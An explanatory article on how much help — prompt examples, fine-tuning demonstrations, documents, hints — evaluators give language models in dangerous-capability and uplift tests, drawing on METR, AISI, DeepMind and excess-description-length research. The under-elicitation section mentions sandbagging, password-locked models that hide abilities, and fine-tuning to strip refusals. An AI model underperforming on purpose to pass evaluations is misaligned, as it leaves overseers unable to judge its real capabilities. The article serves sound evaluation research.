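# How Many Examples, Demonstrations and Documents to Give a Model in Capability and Uplift Evaluations

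## What is elicitation, and why does the amount of help matter?

Elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Companies and government institutes do this when they test whether a language model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They have to, because the score depends heavily on how they run the test.

In an invented example, a company gives a model 100 questions on finding faults in industrial software. Given only the questions, the model gets 31 right. The testers then place five solved questions before each new one, and the score rises to 44. They replace the solved questions with the software's manual and get 58. Finally, they remove the manual, train the model on 200 other questions paired with good answers, and get 67. The company had decided beforehand that any score above 50 would require stronger safeguards before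 release. The first two scores fall below that threshold and the last two exceed it, and the testers don't know which to trust. The model may have scored only 31 because it misread the answer format, and it may have reached 58 because the manual contains the fix for a quarter of the questions.

Differences this large do occur. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 computer and reasoning tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small web service. The raw model, with a short example of the expected behaviour in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had given its usual training to follow instructions, succeeded on 30% with the same simple software around it. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at each step. This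 raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain from 5% to 30% was about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with METR's best software. It partly reflects the fact that METR spent only a day or two on the raw model's prompt, and all of these models are old. Still, anyone who had tested only the raw version would have badly underestimated GPT-4.

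### What testers use the scores for

Dangerous-capability evaluations inform decisions about safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's process. The developer first works out how a person could cause severe harm with a model, then sets a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase that person's ability to do harm compared with existing tools. The developer can't test this directly, for instance by asking an amateur to make a pathogen, so it picks proxy tasks that should track the dangerous ability. These may be multiple-choice questions, open questions marked by an expert, or practical tasks that the model does with software tools. Because developers can't test constantly, they also set an alert level below the threshold to leave time to prepare.

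If the model does badly on the proxy tasks, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to cause the harm and needs no special safeguards. Shah and colleagues call this an inability safety case. The argument depends entirely on the model's failure, but a model can fail either because it can't do the task or because the testers didn't get it to. Elicitation allows the developer to set the second explanation aside.

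An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers give one group access to the model and another the resources they would otherwise have, then measure uplift as the difference in results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network that joins nine countries and the European Union, gives an internet search as an example of such resources. A model's score on a capability test may not predict its uplift. A model that scores 67 alone may add nothing for people who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, or who could have found the same answers online, while a model with a middling score may add a lot for someone who can correct its mistakes. Shah and colleagues recommend human trials for thresholds that concern uplift, where proxy tasks leave it unclear how much the model would help different attackers. People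 in these trials also need instructions, practice and reading material, so the designers must decide how much of each to provide.

### Four kinds of worked material

Worked material is anything relevant to the task that the evaluator supplies. It comes in four kinds, each affecting a different part of the test.

Examples in the prompt are solved cases that the model reads before the one it has to solve. Researchers call each example a shot, so a zero-shot test has none, a few-shot test has a handful and a many-shot test has hundreds or more. Examples change the prompt but not the model's parameters (the numbers set during training that determine its output), so they don't carry over to the next conversation. They mostly convey the format and length of a good answer and how much working to show.

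Demonstrations are also tasks paired with good answers, but the evaluator trains the model on them. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters, so it affects every later prompt, including prompts about questions not among the demonstrations. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss. A large enough run can also teach the model something new, and the evaluator can't distinguish the two from the score alone.

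Reference documents change which facts the model has available. The evaluator may paste a manual or research paper into the prompt, or let the model search a collection of documents. The model still has to find the relevant passage and apply it, so its score measures reading and reasoning more than memory. How appropriate that measure is depends on whether the people the evaluator worries about could get the same documents.

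Hints and partial solutions reduce how much of the task the model has to do. If the evaluator names the file that contains the fault, the model no longer has to search for it. If the evaluator supplies the first six steps of ten, success shows only that the model can do the last four. Under METR's guidelines for elicitation, the tester should supply general facts the model lacks, such as today's date or how its tools work, because the same text could go into every prompt for every task. If the model fails because it lacks a hint that fits only one task, METR counts the failure as a real limitation.

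Material can help a model in ways that its label doesn't indicate. A solved example can contain a fact needed to answer the next question, and a manual that includes a worked repair acts as a hint for any question about that repair. An evaluator therefore has to check the material against each test question before interpreting the score.

### The other parts of elicitation

Much of the help that testers give a model includes no worked examples. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having groups of models criticise one another's work. AISI cites research that found the gains from such techniques comparable to those from using five to twenty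 times more computing power in training.

Most practical tests need a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. METR's simplest scaffold was a loop in which GPT-4 chose an action, ran it, read the result and chose again. A poor scaffold can lower a model's score. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple loop with the same model. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who raised a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times through changes that included tools and step-by-step reasoning.

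Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests, and on most tests a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Testers avoid this by using a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to comply with requests. This also gives a more accurate estimate of the risk, because anyone who steals or downloads a model's parameters can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning.

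When good answers are scarce, testers can use reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise a good result. But RL can strengthen only what the model already produces sometimes, because it needs good attempts to reward.

All of this involves trial and error, which inflates the score. If a tester tries forty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. Testers can avoid this by tuning on a development set and measuring on a separate test set that nobody looks at until the end. NAAIMES calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning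 and 20 to 30% for the final measurement. It considers the absolute number of tuning items more important than the percentage. METR treats a development score far above the test score as a sign that the tuning has overfitted to particular questions.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation measured and the score reachable with better elicitation. The phrase means little until someone says what kind of elicitation and at what cost. Write S(m, b) for the score that a model reaches when testers use method m with budget b, where the budget covers money, computing power, staff time and worked material. If the evaluation reported a score S₀, the gap is

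G(m, b) = S(m, b) − S₀

In the invented case, if the bare run is the reported score, the gap is 13 points relative to five prompt examples and 36 points relative to fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations. Both figures are correct, because the size of the gap depends on which result the reported score is compared with. Shah and colleagues point out that there is also no natural place to stop trying to improve the score, since there will always be another way to do so.

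*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, treats a developer's published result as a lower bound. The result shows what the model did with the developer's own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget, and an outsider with better software or more computing power may get more out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

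Sources differ on what budget the gap should refer to. METR aims to capture the abilities that moderate further effort could bring out. Shah and colleagues use the effort of a motivated bad actor as the yardstick, though they call the right amount an open question. Similarly, the European Union's code of practice for AI requires companies that sign it to match the elicitation that potential misusers could manage.

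Readers of developers' reports often can't tell which standard a company met. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers disclosed about a leading model of that year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts in varying detail. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentioned helpful-only versions but didn't specify which tests used them. The comparison listed "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done the work without reporting it, but outsiders have no basis for estimating the gap in their results.

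### Two ways to get the amount wrong

When evaluators give a model too little help, the test can miss an ability the model has, which is called under-elicitation. The developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that this could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions. Users may find the ability after release, because they keep trying new techniques for as long as the model is available, and a developer who has published the parameters can't take them back. A test can also miss an ability despite the evaluators' efforts, because a developer might adjust a model to fail the specific tasks in the test, or the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)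 concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. Better elicitation reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, so evaluators also need methods for bounding how much ability their tests might still miss.

Too much help, or the wrong kind, produces over-assistance, where the model gets credit for the evaluator's work. This happens when a manual contains the answer, a hint solves the one hard step, or fine-tuning teaches the model a skill it did not have. Greenblatt and colleagues guard against this by asking whether a prompt effectively provides the capability, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating single words. Scores can also be too high for other reasons. In its guidelines, METR warns of models that have memorised solutions from their training data and of faulty marking programs that accept wrong answers. But a developer who wants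 a low score could abuse a rule that lets testers discard successes too freely, so METR asks for specific evidence of memorisation before a tester excludes a task. An unusually high score is not enough by itself.

Giving a model too much help can make it seem more dangerous than it is and lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards. These take money to build and get in the way of legitimate users, including biologists and security researchers. Too much help also makes the test less informative. If the material provided contains most of the solution, weak and strong models get nearly the same score, and the developer can no longer see a dangerous ability approaching from one model to the next.

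A developer can remove unneeded safeguards later but can't recall a dangerous model once its parameters are public. This is a good reason to give the model more help when in doubt, provided a real attacker could get the same help. It doesn't justify unlimited help, and Shah and colleagues think that even a policy of exceeding the likely attacker's effort would probably be too conservative.

The two errors can cancel out in the total score without either being corrected. Suppose that in the run with the manual, the model refuses 15 questions it could have answered, and the manual gives away the answers to 15 others it could not have answered. The total is still 58, the same as with no refusals and no leaks, so only someone who reads the individual answers will notice the errors.

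## When does help reveal an ability, and when does it supply one?

Reading the individual answers is useful only if the evaluator has a rule for judging them. If a model fails a question alone and passes it with help, the help may have revealed an ability the model already had, or it may have supplied the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues propose an informal rule, since they know of no rigorous one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if at least one reasonable prompt gets the model to exhibit it, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide the capability.

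In the test of translating single French words, putting a dictionary in the prompt breaks this rule, because the model could get full marks by looking up every word, even if it couldn't translate any French without the dictionary. Instructing the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, because that prompt contains no French and any correct translations must come from the model.

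One successful prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability. Showing that it doesn't is much harder, because after a thousand failed prompts there may still be another that works. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from an evaluator if some prompt would elicit it but the evaluator doesn't know that prompt, though the same capability may not be hidden from the developer. To test whether fine-tuning recovers an ability known to be there, Greenblatt and colleagues built models that show certain abilities only when the prompt includes a password.

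The definition deliberately excludes fine-tuning. It covers what people can get from a model through prompts, as customers of an online service do, and what a misaligned model could use by itself. A model can therefore lack a capability under this definition even though someone with its parameters could bring that capability out with a short training run. This matters a great deal if the developer plans to publish the parameters.

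### Cases that the dictionary doesn't settle

Suppose a test on software faults expects a fault code, a comma and a line number, but the model writes a paragraph and the marking program gives it zero. With one solved example in the prompt, the model uses the right layout and scores 60. If the model learned only the layout from the example, the prompt was reasonable, because the layout is a fact about the test and not about software faults. But the model may also have learned something about finding faults, because the example shows a real fault, its location and perhaps a way of tracing it.

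The evaluator can separate these effects by using an example with the same layout from an unrelated subject. If the score still rises to about 60, the layout explains the gain. If it rises only to 20, something in the solved fault mattered as well. Even then, the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the example taught the model a method or prompted it to use one it already had.

Whether a document supplies the ability also depends on the task. If a model uses the same dictionary to translate a page of a novel, it has to choose among several English words for many of the French ones, and the dictionary explains little about how to join them into sentences. A model that translates the page well has contributed most of the skill itself. A crude check is to give the same document to a much weaker model. If the weaker model scores nearly as well, the document is probably supplying the ability.

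A manual that anyone can download is harder to classify. If it states the fix for a fault, it fails the test of a reasonable prompt on that question, just as the dictionary does. But an attacker could download it too. Testing the model without the manual fairly measures what the model knows, but may badly underestimate what someone could do with the model. The evaluator needs scores with and without the manual, and should report the higher one as the performance of the model with the manual. That score still matters if the model didn't "possess" the ability, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the manual's contents.

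### Missing facts and missing hints

If a model fails because it lacks a general fact, such as what language models are usually good at, METR calls the failure spurious and lets the evaluator correct it even during the final test. METR considers the failure real if the model lacks task-specific facts or doesn't know a technical subject. The evaluator should try to remove real failures on the development set but has to count any that remain on the test set.

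A useful hint for a particular task usually has to come from someone who already knows what makes it difficult, so a model's success with the hint partly measures that person's knowledge. Writing the date into a prompt doesn't raise this problem, because anyone can do it without knowing what the task is.

METR also requires that the fix for a spurious failure work on nearly all other kinds of task. A software manual doesn't meet this requirement, even though the evaluator could paste it into all 100 prompts of a test on that software, so not knowing the product counts as a real limitation. Like the dictionary rule, this is a judgement about the model alone and doesn't settle what an attacker with the manual could do.

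METR does allow evaluators to give the model some information specific to a single task. When people attempt a task to establish how hard it is, they may rely on information the model never receives, such as a fact that rules out most of the possible solutions. METR treats this as a bug in the task, which the evaluator can correct to make the comparison between the model and the people fair.

When METR published the guidelines in 2024, it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using them or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure form natural groups.

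METR later applied the categories to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as trade-offs, where a fix for one task might make the model worse at others. It then looked at ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. METR rewound each run to that point, sampled several new actions from the model and continued with the first that avoided the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

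This repair gave the model no facts about the tasks, but someone did choose among the model's actions. METR argues that models could identify this kind of mistake themselves. GPT-4 Turbo, which METR considered weaker than GPT-4o, spotted the mistake in all 20 cases METR tried. If a weaker model can do the checking, the person isn't supplying expert skill. The experiment gives only modest support to the idea that spurious failures are easy to fix, because it used just ten selected runs and some of the four might have succeeded on an ordinary second attempt.

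### How to measure what fine-tuning adds

An evaluator can read a prompt and judge whether it gives the answer away. Reading fine-tuning demonstrations is less informative, because they may change how the model answers thousands of other questions. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning brings back a hidden ability or recreates one that was lost.

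*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes elicitation, in which training brings out an ability already latent in the model, from teaching, in which the model acquires the ability from the training data. To measure the difference, the paper proposes excess description length (EDL), which is the amount of useful information, in bits, that the model takes from that data.

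The calculation starts with the surprisal of each correct answer, which is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability. If the probability is p, the surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1 gives 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/8 gives 3 bits.

The evaluator shows the model the first training question and records the model's loss on the correct answer. The model then trains on that question and answer. The evaluator repeats this for every example and adds up the losses. The evaluator records each loss before the model trains on that example, so memorising the answer afterwards can't reduce it.

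Training may then continue with more passes over the same data. When it ends, the evaluator measures the average cost per label on a separate test set. This is the final model's test loss, the part that it still can't predict. The evaluator multiplies it by the number of training examples, n, and subtracts the result from the first total:

EDL = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its label, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model's parameters before it trains on that example. ℓ is the loss in bits, θ* is the final parameters, and L_test is the test loss.

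Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the untrained model and agree on how to train it. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the labels to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so that expected labels take few bits and surprising ones take many. After each label, both train their copies on it. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the sum in the formula is the total length of her messages. Some of those bits describe details that even the final model couldn't have predicted. Subtracting them leaves the information that helps the model with new questions.

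Random labels provide a useful check. Suppose every question has four options and the "correct" one is chosen at random. Each label takes 2 bits to encode when the model first sees it, so 100 labels take 200 bits. The model may memorise all of them, but its test loss on new questions will still be 2 bits per label. The EDL is therefore 200 − 100 × 2 = 0, however long the training lasted.

The theory assumes that all training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that each training step, on average, leaves the model no worse at predicting new examples from that distribution. Steps that are too large can violate the second condition, as can training long after the model has begun to overfit. When both conditions hold, the expected EDL is never negative, though a single measurement can fall slightly below zero by chance.

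### Elicitation and teaching in two invented runs

In the first invented run, a model trains on four labels that cost 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits. The final test loss is 0.5 bits. The labels cost 5 bits in total, and the final model would still need 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits for four new ones, so

EDL = 5 − 2 = 3 bits

In the second run, another model trains on a thousand labels that cost 2 bits each on average. Its final test loss is 1 bit, so

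EDL = (1,000 × 2) − (1,000 × 1) = 1,000 bits

Suppose that both models started with an average loss of 3 bits on new questions, the same loss as giving each correct answer a probability of 1/8. The four-label model improved by 2.5 bits per question after absorbing 3 bits of information. The thousand-label model had to absorb 1,000 bits to improve by 2 bits per question. Such a large improvement from so little information suggests that the four-label model already had most of what it needed. The thousand-label model seems to have built the ability from its training data.

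A zero-shot test couldn't have separated the two models, because they began with the same performance, though possibly for different reasons. The thousand-label model might have been guessing among eight answers because it didn't know the subject, while the four-label model might have known the subject but not what kind of response the evaluator wanted. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this second problem with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model can be good at arithmetic and still not know which to give.

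A single example can remove all of this uncertainty. If the model is choosing between eight equally likely rules, and each predicts a different label for the training question, the loss on the correct label is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and seeing that label eliminates seven of the rules. An ideal learner would then answer every later question using the remaining rule. Actual models adjust more gradually, which is why the hypothetical losses fall to 1 bit and then to 0.5 instead of dropping straight to their final level.

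More examples alone don't explain the difference in EDL. If the four-label run had continued to 1,000 labels, with each additional label taking 0.5 bits, the total would have been 5 + (996 × 0.5) = 503 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 bits leaves an EDL of 3 bits again, because the extra 996 examples taught the model nothing useful.

Teaching produces a different pattern as the dataset grows. In one of Donoway and colleagues' simplified models, a task consists of K separate concepts, and the learner has to see an example of each. Every concept adds Δ bits to the loss on its questions until the learner has seen it. The expected EDL per example is then approximately

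EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

In a hypothetical case, there are 100 equally common types of software fault, and each type adds 2 bits until the model has seen an example of it. If examples are drawn at random, the model needs about 519 on average to see all 100 types. The table compares this case with the extended four-label run.

| Training examples | EDL per example, extended four-label run | EDL per example, 100 fault types |
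|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 20 | 0.15 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 179 | 0.02 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.003 bits | 0.20 bits |

In the four-label run, the amount learned per example falls from the start. With the 100 fault types, it rises at first because the early examples cover so few faults that they barely help with new questions. It peaks at about 179 examples, then falls as repeats become common. At 20 examples, the amount learned per example is nearly equal in the two cases, so an evaluator who measured only at that size might treat them as the same. The evaluator needs to measure it at several training sizes, along with the change in test loss.

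Experiments support this distinction. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill beforehand could change the pattern on a later task from teaching to elicitation, cutting the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled what the model had learned. *Bits That Count* found separate patterns for elicitation and teaching across several model families and kinds of task. A single example was sometimes enough for elicitation, and in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap.

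### What can distort the measurement

EDL depends on how the evaluator trains the model. Suppose the evaluator repeats the four-label run with a much lower learning rate, so each parameter update is smaller. The labels now take 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 bits to encode, 9 in total, but extra passes over the data still bring the test loss down to 0.5. The EDL is now 7 bits instead of 3, although the model, the data and the final performance are the same. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the training method fixed when comparing tasks or models. An evaluator who finds a high EDL should try a more efficient method before concluding that the model had to learn the ability from scratch.

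Learning the answer format causes a different problem. If every label begins with "The answer is", the model may quickly learn to predict those words without getting any better at predicting the answer. The amount learned per example can then fall after the first few examples, just as it does in elicitation. An evaluator who stops there may conclude that the model had a latent ability, when it has only learned an opening phrase. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the model's predictions of the answer itself, or teaching the format first, for instance with a few examples in the prompt. The same problem occurred with the solved example that raised a score by showing the layout.

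An average over a whole test can also hide a narrow but important ability. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the loss by 5 bits per question on the 2% of questions that concern one dangerous procedure and changes nothing else. The average improvement is only 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 bits per question, but the 5-bit reduction may be the most important result of the run for a developer worried about that procedure. The evaluator would have to test those questions separately, with matching training data.

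EDL also doesn't show how the model improved. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test tends to be the longest, the model can learn to choose long options. That lowers its test loss as long as the test questions share the flaw, so this habit counts as useful information under EDL.

To apply the theory, an evaluator must be able to train the model and see its probabilities for the correct answers. An outside tester with access only to finished text can do neither. Four labels are enough for an illustration but not for a conclusion about a real model, because a result from one small dataset may be largely chance. The theory covers only fine-tuning on demonstrations, and Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work.

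### Abilities between present and absent

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't sort every case into either elicitation or teaching, because a model can partly know something. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied this by training a model to match terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary, with their unique identifiers. Before training, the model already had latent knowledge of some pairs, meaning that the information was present but the model didn't reliably produce it when it always chose its most likely output.

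The model learned those pairs more accurately than the others, and it learned the ones with high latent knowledge sooner than the ones with moderate latent knowledge, so the study treats learning a fact as a matter of speed and not as a yes-or-no event. One possible explanation is that where a weak association already exists, fine-tuning may only need to strengthen it, without having to find the right pairing among all the possibilities. The study didn't examine this process directly. If this explanation is right, learning a half-known fact involves both elicitation and teaching, and it may not be useful to classify it as only one of them.

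Success rates have a similar middle ground. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a study of whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning skills, treats a task as beyond a model if its chance of success is practically zero and as feasible if the chance exceeds a chosen minimum. Results between these thresholds are highly variable. If a model fails all 128 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends to about 3/128, or 2.3%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 128 attempts in more than a quarter of such tests. At that rate, someone who could make a thousand attempts and recognise a correct one would expect about ten successes.

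For a safety decision, the money and effort needed to get a model from its current performance to a dangerous level usually matter more than whether the process is called revealing an ability or supplying one. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while a missing one presents a higher barrier. This is a reasonable starting point, but bits don't measure money or difficulty. A missing ability may be cheap to teach if a thousand demonstrations are free to download, while a latent one may require a single demonstration that only a few experts can produce.

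## How many examples should go in the prompt?

Solved examples in the prompt are the easiest kind of worked material to give a model. They require no training run or access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester with an ordinary customer account can use them. But no single number of examples suits every model and task. Some scores keep rising past a hundred examples, while others peak much earlier. Several reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have scored lower with a few examples than with none.

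### What an example can do

A solved example shows the model how to lay out an answer, a way to work through the problem, and what the task is. In the invented test on software faults, a model that sees only the question might suggest a repair when the correct answer is the fault's location. An example may also contain new information, such as the meaning of an obscure fault code.

An evaluator can separate these effects by damaging the examples in different ways and checking how much of the gain survives each time. In the invented test, five examples raised the score from 31 to 44. Suppose the evaluator keeps the five questions but shuffles their answers so that each question has the wrong one. If the score stays at 44, the gain didn't depend on matching each question to its correct answer. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the wrong answers may mislead the model into doing worse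 than it would with no examples.

| Change to the examples | What the model can still get from them |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the answers among the questions | Layout, subject and the range of possible answers |
| Delete the working but keep the answers | All of the above, plus which answer goes with which question |
| Replace everything except the closing answer phrase with filler | Part of the layout |
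| Swap the meanings of two labels throughout | Layout, subject and a new rule that contradicts the usual one |

The last change, swapping the labels, tests whether the model learns new information from the examples. A model that follows the swapped labels on later questions must have taken the rule from the prompt.

Min and colleagues (2022) suggested that examples mostly convey the distribution of questions and answers and not their meaning, but they studied only classification. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics and found that much of the apparent benefit of examples came from a scoring fault. The prompt told models to put the answer in a box, but common scoring software for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, took the last number in the output as the answer, so it marked some correct answers wrong. Examples ending in "So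 the answer is" led the models to write answers that the software could read.

When Cheng and colleagues masked more and more of the examples under the faulty scoring, the score fell each time, but some of the gain remained even when only the answer phrase was left. After they corrected the scoring, most of the stronger models did no better with eight examples than with none. In a further test on Qwen2.5 models, replacing half of the text in the examples with filler usually made little difference.

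The weaker models, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, improved significantly with eight examples even under the corrected scoring, so formatting can't explain their gains. Cheng and colleagues think the examples supplied intermediate steps that these models struggled to produce alone. The same prompt can therefore teach some models how to work through a problem while only helping others format their answers.

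Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ELICIT*, had a model answer new questions without examples in the prompt. They first ran the model on 16 solved examples and recorded its internal activations at the end of that prompt. They later added this recording to the model's activations while it read a new question alone. Recordings from maths tasks only raised a Mistral model's maths score from 2.6% to 21.3%. Such a recording has little room for 16 worked solutions, so it probably encodes what the task is and what form the answer takes. This suggests that the model could already do some of the maths, though the experiment doesn't separate recognising the task from formatting the answer correctly.

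### From one example to a thousand

Few-shot prompting became standard after Brown and colleagues (2020) showed that several examples could significantly improve accuracy on a wide range of tasks. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later reported that models continued to benefit from thousands of examples. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) cites both results as background to its tests of a reasoning model.

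Other early work suggested that the first example matters most. *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (2023) compared the usual seven or eight examples with one chosen at random, and accuracy was only 0 to 7% lower with the single example. Longer prompts later made it possible to test many more examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did substantially better with many examples than with a few, across 14 datasets that included images. But *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested eleven open models and found that improvement on summarisation slowed as examples were added, and that some models hardly changed on science and symbolic reasoning.

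*Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025) has one of the more detailed sets of curves. The models sorted Amazon reviews into five classes, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". The examples gave the correct class but left the explanation blank. The table shows percentage accuracy on about 550 test reviews.

| Examples | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 32B model distilled from R1 |
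|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.77 | 71.32 | 71.87 | 64.97 |
| 5 | 81.13 | 68.78 | 71.14 | 69.51 |
| 10 | 79.67 | 70.24 | 76.95 | 73.14 |
| 20 | 84.39 | 78.04 | 80.76 | 73.32 |
| 30 | 91.29 | 79.49 | 80.58 | 75.50 |
| 40 | 86.57 | 86.57 | 79.67 | 77.68 |
| 50 | 82.58 | 81.67 | 81.31 | 79.31 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores highest with 30 examples, then loses almost 9 points as more are added. GPT-4o gets slightly worse before it improves, GPT-4o-mini levels off at about 20, and the distilled model (a smaller one trained on R1's outputs) is still improving at 50. But Huang and Wang used only one set of examples at each count, so R1's peak may be partly due to a lucky set of 30.

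Scores can also fall at much higher counts. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with 256 examples and 73% with 512. At 1,024, the run crashed for lack of memory. Qwen2.5 7B reached 78% on a question-answering task with 256 examples, and its score then declined gradually as more were added. On most tasks it needed 256 to 512 examples to do its best, far more than an evaluator would usually try.

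The same examples can help one model and harm another. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) found that GPT-4o's score on difficult questions about images of materials rose from 52.17% with no examples to 73.52% with 16, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples. On hard logic problems that also involve arithmetic, *LogiNumSynth* (2025) found no consistent trend between zero and five examples in six models.

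Leaving examples out of the prompt can sharply lower a model's score on agent tasks. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), GPT-4o scored 89.09 on one agent task with a few examples and 5.45 without them. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 83.64 to 10.91. Agent tasks often require commands in an exact form, so much of the drop could come from not showing the models that form, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. An evaluator who tested only without examples would have concluded that both models could barely do the task.

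### When examples make reasoning models worse

In DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. They recommend describing the problem and specifying the output format without examples. Huang and Wang's results for the same model show that the warning doesn't hold for every task.

Nori and colleagues had seen a similar drop in OpenAI's o1-preview. They ran it three times on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, and adding five examples to the prompt significantly lowered its accuracy. Across their other medical tests, examples were neutral or harmful on average, whereas taking a majority vote over several attempts helped every time. However, o1-preview already scored 96.0% on MedQA without examples. Nori and colleagues suspect this is close to the highest possible score, because some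 questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. On a test like this, harm from examples is easy to detect, but the score has almost no room to rise if they help.

Harder questions avoid that problem. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the Qwen3 and R1-distilled families on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 to use as examples, with full solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. One example lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%. Accuracy fell even for the distilled models, which had been trained on solutions in the same style.

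Wang, Liang and colleagues identify two reasons an example can fail to help. The model may treat a target question that resembles the example as the same problem, and copy steps or even the answer. It may also fail to transfer a useful method from the example. In one case, the target problem concerned a row of chairs in which no chosen chair could have chosen chairs on both sides, so the model should have listed forbidden groups of three. The example had listed every forbidden pair of neighbours, and the model instead ruled out any two adjacent chairs, which is a much stricter condition.

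Their remedy shows that the examples did contain useful information. The model first compares the example with the target and writes down which techniques should carry over, then solves the target without seeing the example's solution. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% on AIME with this method, up from 34.0% with direct answering, and o1-mini gained 2.7 points. The procedure takes extra computing power, but Wang, Liang and colleagues report that it also beat methods that only spend more computing power on each question. A low few-shot score may therefore mean that the evaluator presented the examples badly.

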